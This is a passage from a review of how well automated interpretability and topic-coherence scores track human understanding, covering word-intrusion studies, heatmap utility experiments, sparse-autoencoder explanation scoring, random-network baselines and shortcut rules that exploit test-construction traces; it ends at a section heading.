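Part of the disagreement comes from rare words, since NPMI can be high for obscure words that mostly occur together. Dirichlet-VAE produced the topic "inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr 9mo nyse outst dec", a list of abbreviations from company earnings reports. Its NPMI was 0.56, but people gave it an average rating of 1.6. Another topic, "medicaid medicare hospitals welfare uninsured patients", had an NPMI of only 0.13, probably because its words often appear separately. People rated it 2.8, and 96% of them found the intruder.

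Participants knew the words over 90% of the time for LDA and the Embedded Topic Model, but only 70% of the time for Dirichlet-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, Dirichlet-VAE's results improved, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

The earlier studies were unlikely to reveal this problem, because their models seldom produced such topics. On Wikipedia, the average NPMI of a topic's top five words was 0.156 for LDA and 0.256 for Dirichlet-VAE. Hoyle and colleagues point out that some neural models score far above the range in which anyone had compared NPMI with human judgement. Within that range, a higher score usually meant a more readable topic, and researchers assumed the same would be true above it.

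Hoyle and colleagues also suspect that word embeddings are a more direct cause, because they contain much the same co-occurrence information as NPMI. A model that uses them might therefore produce high-scoring lists that don't explain the collection well. Their experiment gives this idea little support, since the Embedded Topic Model, the only one of the three built on embeddings, had the lowest NPMI.

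The studies differed in their texts as well as their models. Chang and colleagues had removed proper nouns because early participants needed too much encyclopedic knowledge, whereas Hoyle and colleagues kept names and treated each as a single word. The participants were different too, and the correlations pool all three models, including LDA, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to neural models. The comparison does show that a validation applies to a score together with the models, texts and readers in the study. It may no longer hold when any of these change, even if the formula stays the same.

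### Philosophy journals and philosophy students

In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested coherence on specialised text with readers who knew the subject, ten philosophy undergraduates. They trained six kinds of model, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, on 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals. Five students did 330 word-intrusion tasks.

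Top2Vec had the highest C_v coherence at every size, from 0.72 to 0.80, but the students did worst on its topics, finding 69% of the intruders. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, from 0.52 to 0.62, and the students did best on its topics, finding 90%. Both models group documents by their embeddings. Top2Vec then lists the words whose embeddings are nearest the centre of each group, while BERTopic lists words distinctive of the group's documents.

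Prouteau and colleagues say the confidence intervals are too wide for firm conclusions about which model is better. The smallest versions had only ten topics, with five readers per topic. Coherence and word intrusion rank the six kinds of model in roughly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6, but with only six points that could easily happen by chance. The study is better evidence that coherence can fail badly for a particular model than that it generally ranks models backwards.

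The difficulty of the task also varied between models. Students made more mistakes when the intruder was similar in meaning to the topic's words, and the randomly chosen intruders happened to be less similar for BERTopic and Top2Vec. Correcting for this lowered BERTopic's score by only 1.35 percentage points and didn't change the models' ranking. Top2Vec came last even though its intruders should have been easier to spot.

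Diversity, another intrinsic score, did better in the same study. It is the number of different words in all the topics' lists divided by the total length of the lists, so it is 1 when no word appears twice. The study tested it by asking the other five students to judge whether eight words came from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec, whose diversity was nearly perfect, also did best on this task, but the students agreed with one another much less than on word intrusion.

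### What word intrusion leaves out

Word intrusion is a human-grounded test in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, meaning a simplified task that stands in for real use. A bad topic can pass it. Medical experts in a study by Mimno and colleagues described some topics as "chained" because they joined separate ideas through a shared word, as "acids" joins "fatty" and "nucleic". One chained topic linked cannabinoids to an unrelated protein, CXCR4, through the word "receptor". Eight out of ten experts still found the intruder, "virus", because it fitted neither half.

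A good topic can also score poorly on word intrusion. Lau and colleagues describe a topic made up of business words plus "loch". People rated it highly, but only a quarter of them found the true intruder, because "loch" looked more out of place. In Hoyle and colleagues' experiment, only 23% found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker". The topic came from a newspaper that prints property listings, and anyone who had seen the documents would have realised it was sensible.

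A low correlation between coherence and word intrusion could be partly due to flaws in the word intrusion task. Such flaws would also weaken the original case for coherence, which rested on the same kinds of human task. In *Topic model or topic twaddle?*, Doogan and Buntine (2021) object that these tasks differ from how people actually use topic models, so good results on them don't show how well a model will work in practice.

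### Using a topic to sort documents

Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, designed a test closer to that use. Each participant reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from a topic and writes a label for it, such as "healthcare". They then rate how well each of seven other documents fits the label, from 1 to 5, and rank those documents. A topic scores well if people's ratings and rankings match the model's estimates of how strongly each document belongs to it. The test therefore measures the topic's documents as well as its word list.

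The study used two collections, Wikipedia articles and summaries of US Congress bills, and took eight topics from each of three models per collection. LDA, run with software about 20 years old, did best, followed by a neural model and then BERTopic. For several BERTopic topics, people thought the documents the model rated most typical fitted worse than the others.

BERTopic had the most readable word lists in the philosophy study, so a model can apparently be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. The collections were different, which may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that BERTopic assigns each document to a single topic, which need not make the word lists harder to read but leaves out documents that belong only partly to a topic.

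NPMI did not predict which topics would do well with human participants. On the Wikipedia topics, its rank correlation with the human results was −0.15 for the ratings and −0.18 for the rankings, while a single participant's correlation with the others was 0.41 for the ratings and 0.34 for the rankings. On the bills, NPMI's correlations were about zero, but single participants reached only 0.09 and 0.18, so the bills were unlikely to show that any score worked. All these figures are uncertain because each collection had only 24 topics.

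Language models also did a slightly simplified version of the three steps. When judging individual documents, most of the larger models agreed with the participants at least as well as another participant did. They were less reliable at ranking whole topics. Qwen-2.5-72B did best on the Wikipedia ratings, reaching 0.48, but reached only 0.22 on the bills.

This procedure resembles detection scoring, except that the researchers compared the language models with people doing the same task. The comparison used only English texts, and the participants were not experts with a research question. A single language model also replaces only one reader, so its results cannot show whether several readers would have understood a topic differently.

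### Screening out bad topics

A score that can't distinguish between good models might still help remove plainly bad topics. The best evidence comes from Mimno and colleagues, whose experts had judged 15 of the 20 lowest-coherence topics bad, 4 intermediate and 1 good. Deleting those 20 would have reduced the share of bad topics from 25% (37 of 148) to 17% (22 of 128). This is a real improvement for the loss of one good topic, though more than half of the bad topics would remain. Mimno and colleagues recommend combining several measures and letting users set the threshold.

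Those topics came from LDA and were not scored with NPMI. In Hoyle and colleagues' later experiment, the Medicare topic had an NPMI of 0.13. A topic about city government had 0.09, although every participant found its intruder. A cut-off at 0.15 would have deleted both and kept the topic made up of earnings abbreviations. Anyone screening topics this way should read the word lists before deleting any. Reading 20 lists of ten words takes only a few minutes.

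## Explanation scores tested against human performance

Most topic-model studies asked whether readers could make sense of a list of words. Researchers can test explanations of AI models more strictly with forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict what the model will do. They can run this test on several kinds of explanation, compute an automated score for each, and check whether the highest-scoring explanations also improve people's predictions most.

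### Measuring the gain

Accuracy alone does not show that an explanation helped, because people can often guess what a model will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore compared participants who learned from explanations with others who saw the same examples without them:

utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

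A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Participants saw explanations only while learning, then predicted the model's decisions on new images without them. If participants had also seen explanations during the test, an explanation that merely encoded the model's answer would have produced perfect predictions without teaching anyone how the model works. Each participant belonged to only one group, so that improvement through practice could not be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. A control group saw heatmaps of the most eye-catching parts of each image, computed without the model, to account for the possibility that any heatmap would make people look more carefully.

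How much an explanation helps also depends on who makes the predictions and on the test questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people and language models predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without the model's explanation of its answer to a related question. Both people and language models predicted better with the explanation, but the weaker of two language-model judges gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15. When the questions included extra background facts, the stronger judge was right 63% of the time without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one, so it had less room to improve. A study with experts may likewise find little benefit in explanations that would help beginners a lot.

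### Heatmaps and faithfulness scores

The earlier comparisons used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) showed 62 online workers photographs of happy and angry faces with only some of the pixels visible. They used one of three heatmap methods to select those pixels and increased the share shown in steps from 5% to 60%. People recognised the emotion most accurately with guided backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then plain gradients. For the automated score, they gave the same masked images to the neural network and measured its performance. This score did not rank the methods consistently, and plain gradients sometimes came first.

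Biessmann and Refiano concluded that the two kinds of measure are not correlated, but they give no correlation coefficient, and one based on three methods would mean little. Their participants also named the emotion on the face instead of predicting the network's answer. A method that always outlined the mouth might help people name the emotion even if the network didn't use the mouth. The experiment therefore shows that the pixels most useful to a person need not be the ones most useful to the network, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood the network.

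Colin and colleagues asked people to predict how a model would classify images. Of 1,150 participants, 723 passed the checks and were included in the analysis. In the first of three tasks, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. Participants had three rounds, each with five images to learn from and seven to predict. The table gives the utility of each method.

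| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (ignores the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Explanations made a large practical difference on the first task. People without them predicted the model correctly 56% to 66% of the time, depending on the round, compared with 78% to 86% for people who had learned from Grad-CAM heatmaps. Across all groups the effect was smaller, with an effect size η² (the share of the variation in accuracy that the groups account for) of 0.089 for huskies and wolves and 0.042 for leaves. No method significantly beat the no-explanation group on the foxes, and only SmoothGrad did so on both of the other tasks.

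Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a faithfulness score called Deletion. It removes pixels in order of importance on the heatmap and measures how fast the model's confidence falls, much as comprehensiveness does for words. The relation was weak and possibly negative. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Faithfulness also didn't explain why heatmaps failed on foxes. Choosing a heatmap by its Deletion score would not have helped on these tasks, though six methods per task are too few to rule out a moderate positive relation.

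A likely reason is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influence the model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A heatmap can be perfectly faithful in highlighting a fox's ears without showing which ear shape indicates a kit fox. Colin and colleagues found that the more similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the heatmaps helped. These regions were very similar for the two fox classes, whichever method produced the heatmap.

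### A score designed to predict people

A score designed to predict human performance did much better than Deletion, which was not designed for that purpose, but the score was tested on a simpler task.

The human data came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which studied units of vision models, such as single neurons or channels that apply the same filter across a whole image. Each unit was explained by a set of example images, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Participants saw two new images and picked the one they thought activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, and 76,000 of them passed all quality checks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80%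 of the time, and newer, larger models were no easier to understand than a much older one.

That figure is for the easiest version, in which the two test images were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. With slightly less extreme test images, from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply. With artificial example images, it fell almost to chance. People could therefore recognise a unit's extreme cases without knowing much about the rest of its behaviour. Top-and-random scoring has the same weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict how well people would do from two simple measures, how concentrated a unit's activity is within an image and how rarely the unit is active, but neither worked reliably.

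A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which replaces the participant with a model of image similarity. They used DreamSim, whose developers had tuned it to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, q⁺ and q⁻ the corresponding test images, and s(q, E) the average similarity of a test image to a set of examples. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

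p = σ( α · { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] } )

The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to one half. The constant α sets how confident the predictions are and is the only quantity fitted to human responses. The score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images.

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has averages of 0.35 and 0.40. The expression in braces is 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35, which is positive, so the score predicts that people will usually choose correctly.

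The score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.98 across the models in the human study and 0.80 across single units. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so the human figures are noisy, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect score would reach only 0.82 across units. They then ran the task with 236 new people, using the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in two models that nobody had yet tested. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. Because the prediction was made in advance, this result is much better evidence than a correlation with old data, and it is one of the clearest cases of an intrinsic score tracking human performance.

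The score measures whether the images that activate a unit look alike and differ from those that don't. It does not involve a written description or the unit's effect on the model's decisions. An untrained network scores well above chance, although its units have learned nothing. People might also do well on such a network, since a random filter could respond to something visible, such as bright images. In that case the score would still predict performance correctly, and the flaw would be in the task.

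Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found models that classify images more accurately tend to have less interpretable units (a correlation of −0.54). People had tested only nine models, so this conclusion depends on the score working equally well for the rest. Topic-model researchers made a similar assumption about coherence, and it failed for newer models.

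### Passing the test by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could still see the weakly activating examples, so they could eliminate the test image that resembled them.

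This changes a result of the 2023 study, in which ResNet-50 seemed easier to understand than ViT-B/32 because participants were 83% accurate on it and 80% accurate on ViT-B/32. Those participants beat the new baselines, set by uninformed participants, by 23 points on ResNet-50 and about 26 on ViT-B/32, so the ranking reverses. The Machine Interpretability Score probably has the same problem, because its formula also rewards similarity to the weak examples. Its validation used the raw accuracy figures, so the correlation of 0.98 doesn't show how much of people's accuracy came from understanding the units.

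To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. In both, participants see nine images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps, plus an artificial image. In one task, they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words, and a model trained on images and text measures how well the description matches the image regions that activate the feature most. Colin and colleagues call this match plausibility, but unlike plausibility as defined earlier, it does not depend on a reader's opinion. They used SAE features from six vision models and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. The chance score is 50 for clicking and 0.19 for the match.

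| Model | Clicking | Match of description | Participants' confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

The correlation between the clicking and description tasks was 0.84. This is encouraging because the tasks are so different, but with only six models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. Both tasks also used the same example images and heatmaps, so a fault in those would affect both.

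One intrinsic measure, the concentration of a feature's heatmap, closely tracked the human results. It ranges from 0 for activity spread evenly over the image to 1 for activity at a single pixel. Its rank correlation was 0.91 with clicking and 0.99 with the match of descriptions. The 2023 study found no reliable relation for a similar measure, but the results are compatible because that study compared individual units, while these correlations compare averages for whole models. Colin and colleagues also tested several other properties on the same six models, which makes a high correlation by chance more likely. Their measure needs to be tested on new models, as the Machine Interpretability Score was successfully tested on new units.

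### Features of language models

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) adapted the word-intrusion task from topic modelling to language models. A participant sees five short texts with certain words highlighted. Four of them activate the same SAE feature, and the participant has to find the one that doesn't. The human participants were Paulo and Belrose, who averaged 64% on 105 features, where guessing would give 20%. On texts with the strongest activations, they averaged 78%.

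They then compared their own accuracy on each feature with four automated scores. One of these, example embedding, resembles the Machine Interpretability Score but measures the similarity of texts.

| Automated score | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder task done by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

In a separate comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the intruder task had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human results. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52, so agreement with humans depends on the language model used. Fuzzing may have done better than detection because, like the intruder task, it marks particular words.

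The human participants saw no written explanations, so a high correlation for fuzzing means that explanations tend to score well when a person can see what a feature's texts have in common. It does not show that the better of two explanations for the same feature gets the higher fuzzing score. The only participants were two interpretability researchers, so the results also don't show how other people would do.

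A few smaller studies did give people the explanations. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. However, all the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse with low-scoring explanations. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's scoring judgements matched human judgements 97.3% of the time. This supports using a language model in place of a person on the same task, but doesn't measure what people learn from an explanation.

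### When experts' explanations score lower

In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that explanations by people who had studied a feature closely scored poorly, although they should score well if the score tracks understanding. They compared explanations of 27 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Some came from an explainer model run with Delphi, EleutherAI's software. Others came from an AI agent that could also test its ideas on new sentences and change a feature's activation. The rest came from interpretability researchers with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and scored all three sets. The embedding score in the table measures how close an explanation is in meaning to the texts that activate the feature.

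| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best average on only one of the 27 features. In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare the experts' 58% with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is for detection alone and the other two are averages. Averaged the same way, the experts' score was 14 points below the agent's.

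The experts may have written worse explanations. Guessing would give about 50% on detection, so their descriptions hardly helped the scorer. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, which also included "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%. If the extra phrases rarely matter, the short version is the better summary, and a human reader might prefer it too.

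Alternatively, the score may measure something different from what the experts were trying to provide. One expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That describes the feature's effect on the model's output, which detection does not test. The explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input texts scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effects. The experts also tried to cover weak activations, which are far more numerous than strong ones and much less consistent. This led them to add qualifications that the scorer seemed to have trouble applying.

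For features like the one about applications, the second reading is clearly right. For the others, the evidence is mixed. The experts' embedding scores were nearly as high as the automated ones, which suggests the experts identified the right subject but described it in a form that Haiku could not easily use. But the claim that the experts' explanations were better rests on criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne drew up themselves. By those criteria, 19 of the first 50 Delphi explanations they examined were inadequate, though only two were factually wrong.

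Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features limit the scores, since many can't be described neatly in one sentence. This could explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but not why the experts did worse than both, since even on the features with the simplest patterns the experts averaged 70.0%, while the best explanations averaged 91.6%.

An experiment with new participants could show which of the two interpretations is right. One group would read the experts' explanations and another would read Delphi's. Both groups would then predict where the features are active in new texts, including texts that activate them only weakly, and how the model's output changes when someone strengthens a feature. If the group with the experts' explanations did better, the problem would lie in the automated score.

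### Ratings and performance

Many studies ask people to rate explanations rather than use them. Ratings can measure whether people find an explanation clear or convincing, which matters if the aim is to get them to read it, but not whether it improves anyone's predictions. In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but were worse at locating them than any other model's features.

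Automated scores don't reliably predict people's ratings of explanations either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 explanations of the form "the model would have called this mushroom edible if it had smelled different". Of seven common automated scores, only the trust score correlated significantly with the ratings overall (0.307). It compares how close the altered case is to real examples of its new class and of other classes. A score for how independent the altered properties are of one another correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for a dataset on obesity. Combining several scores didn't produce reliable predictions. Within a single dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so weaker ones may exist.

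Agreement can be much closer when the raters are specialists. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated explanations of 40 SAE features without seeing the automated scores. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the scores on 38 of the 40, and the other's matched on 37. The study correctly describes this as agreement about plausibility, since neither researcher had to use the explanations to predict anything.

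How well people perform a task is better evidence of their understanding, but only for that task. Someone who can pick out the photograph that activates a unit may be unable to predict what the model would do without that unit.

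## Explanation scores tested with random baselines and repeated runs

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. A faster and less expensive way to test a score is to remove what it should measure and compute it again. A score for what a network has learned should fall when the network has learned nothing, and a score for an explanation should fall when the scorer receives the wrong explanation. If the score stays high, it is at least partly measuring something else. Another test is to repeat the evaluation with different texts or a different explainer and check whether the same features still score highest.

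### Heatmaps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made the first kind of test well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Networks can memorise these labels, but there is no real connection to learn between them and the images.

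Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed when the network did. Guided backpropagation failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized, so they could not have been explaining what those layers had learned. They still looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, much as an edge detector does without using a network.

This may be why the people in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment recognised emotions best from the pixels that guided backpropagation selected.

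### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to explanation scores. They trained SAEs on several of the Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

- Initial weights: the model as it was before any training.
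- Randomised weights: random numbers with the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices.
- Randomised weights with trained embeddings: the same, except that the model keeps its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.
- Control: the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs.

In the first three versions, the network always receives a given word as the same list of numbers, even if those numbers are meaningless. In the control, the list for each word varies, so no feature can respond consistently to any word, and a sound score should be close to chance.

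Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE, mainly with fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's scores overlapped with those of the three random versions, and only the control scored near chance. Detection gave similar results. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the features.

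The overlap was not universal. Random versions of the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M, scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) had also found that the scores separated trained from random models with a single layer. This pattern is unfortunate because people mostly want to use the scores on large models.

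A different measure did separate the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues computed how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation on the texts that activate it most. The entropy is 0 for a feature that is active only on "papers", and log 4, or 2 bits, for one that is equally active on "papers", "essays", "reports" and "theses". In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it stayed low, so most features were active on one token or a few. Only the trained models had features that scored well while being active on many tokens.

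The examples are largely consistent with these numbers. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one feature was active on the word "papers", whether it referred to abrasive papers, academic papers or a driver's documents. In a randomised version, a feature in layer 20 was active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark. The explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but the correct description would have been "the letters 'Stark'". Single-word features are also common in trained models, so entropy is informative about a whole SAE but not about whether the model learned a particular feature.

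### Why a random network can have readable features

One reply is that the high scores in these cases are accurate, because a random network's activations still depend on the text. If a direction in a random network is active only on "papers", then "the word 'papers'" is a correct explanation. It scores high because a reader can use it to predict where the direction will be active in new texts.

Heap and colleagues raise this point themselves and show how it could work. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few ingredients out of many, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

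Wx = (WD)z

Wx contains the same ingredients as x in the same amounts, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that could find the ingredients in x may therefore find them in Wx too. This argument leaves out the non-linear steps in real networks. In simulations, a random two-layer network made its input look sparser, even when the input was pure noise with no ingredients. Both mechanisms may contribute, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in language models.

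They also suggest why language might be a special case. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific meaning, so sparse structure in text tends to match concepts that people recognise. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork (one piece attacking two others) need not correspond to anything rare in the raw record of the moves. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

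The reply seems right about what the score measures, since the score fell sharply in the control, where the activations lost their consistent relation to the words. But the reply doesn't justify the usual interpretation of the score. Researchers often cite high scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned and uses, and an SAE can get the same scores by recovering the vocabulary.

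### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues, whose planted features showed that good reconstruction need not mean good recovery, also ran a random baseline on real models. They kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each active feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions on activations from Gemma-2-2B:

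- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns that activate each feature are random, and training can adjust only the threshold for activity and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

The paper measured interpretability with a version of detection that used 50 active and 50 inactive texts per feature. Among BatchTopK SAEs, the fully trained version scored 0.90 on average and the soft-frozen version 0.88. The paper concluded that such scores can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

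This conclusion depends heavily on the soft-frozen version, which can still learn a great deal in training and so is less random than its name suggests. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by almost 37 degrees. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a useful target can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

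The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse on some measures. For the JumpReLU type, FVE was 0.85 after full training, 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder, 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. The frozen versions came closer to the fully trained ones on sparse probing, which picks the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as being a positive review, from texts without it. A BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder reached 0.70 accuracy, the same as the fully trained version, and one with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. Among more than 70,000 features, one will probably correlate with almost any property by chance.

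The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for an interpretability score, because the score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, and only the encoder determines that. With a random encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so the score did respond to the loss of learned activity patterns. That is still a lot for features that were not trained to respond to anything. But the language model was fully trained, so even a random direction could pick up something the model had learned.

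### Rules that never read the explanation

The baselines so far remove learning from the model or the SAE. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) removes the explanation and measures how well simple rules do on the scoring tests without reading the texts either. The rules use only traces of how the software assembled the test, such as how many tokens it marked.

The clearest case comes from fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their explanations, stores the results of many fuzzing runs. In a text where the feature is active, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. A text where the feature is inactive has no such tokens, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in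 the active texts, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so inactive texts usually get more marks than active ones.

Here is a small invented test for the seal feature.

| Text | Activations above zero | Marked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| a seal slid off the rock | seal 8, slid 1 | 1 |
| the boat passed a sleeping seal | sleeping 1, seal 6 | 1 |
| one seal barked at another seal | seal 7, seal 5 | 2 |
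| the seal slept | seal 5 | 1 |
| the soup needs a little salt | none | 2 |
| the train was late again | none | 2 |

The active texts have 2, 2, 2 and 1 active tokens, an average of 1.75, so n is 2. In the first text the threshold is 2.4, so only "seal" gets a mark. The rule "answer no if a text has exactly two marks, and yes otherwise" is right about three of the four active texts and both inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on active and inactive texts, so the rule scores ½(0.75 + 1), or 0.875. It would score the same if the explanation were "medieval castles", because it uses only the number of marks.

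In one of the stored runs, for a feature of GPT-2 Small, all 20 active texts had one mark and all 5 inactive texts had two, so the rule classified all 25 correctly. Over 1,001 runs on 500 randomly chosen features, the rule's balanced accuracy averaged 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Inactive texts had an average of 3.6 marks, and active texts had 1.9.

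### The limit on what such rules can achieve

Chen also gives an upper bound for any rule that uses only the marks. Suppose a rule answers "yes" for some set A of mark patterns. It is right about a share P₊(A) of the active texts and a share 1 − P₋(A) of the inactive ones, so

balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + P₊(A) − P₋(A))

The largest value that the difference P₊(A) − P₋(A) can take, over all possible sets A, is the total variation distance (TV) between the marks on active texts and the marks on inactive texts. Therefore

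balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

For a count of marks, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. In the seal test, three quarters of the active texts have one mark and a quarter have two, while all the inactive texts have two. TV is therefore ½(0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75, and the bound is 0.875. The rule above reaches this bound, so no other rule based on the number of marks could do better on this test.

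The bound also suggests a fix: have the software draw the marks on inactive texts from the same distribution as those on active texts. TV is then zero and no rule based on marks alone can beat a coin toss, so a scorer that still does well must be using the words.

### Other traces in the test data

Simulation scoring has a similar problem with position. Neuronpedia's stored examples for GPT-2 Small are 17 tokens long, and the software cut most of them so that the highest activation falls on the middle token, the ninth. Over the 500 features, 91.3% of the active examples peak there. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all the others, without using the explanations, gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. On a smaller set of the same kind, two models that read the explanations reached only 0.48 and 0.39.

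Top-and-random scoring rewards knowing which texts activate a neuron. On 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted each text's true average activation for every token in it. These predictions can't distinguish one word of a text from another, but their average correlation was 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. No real scorer could make them, because they require the true activations, but they show how high an explanation can score by identifying the right kind of text without identifying the right word.

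EleutherAI's current Delphi program leaves a different trace because it always marks the same position in inactive texts. A rule that checks only this position had a balanced accuracy of 0.978 on test data that Chen built by reimplementing Delphi's procedure. Detection avoids at least the traces left by marks, because it shows the scorer unmarked texts.

### What the counting rule does and doesn't prove

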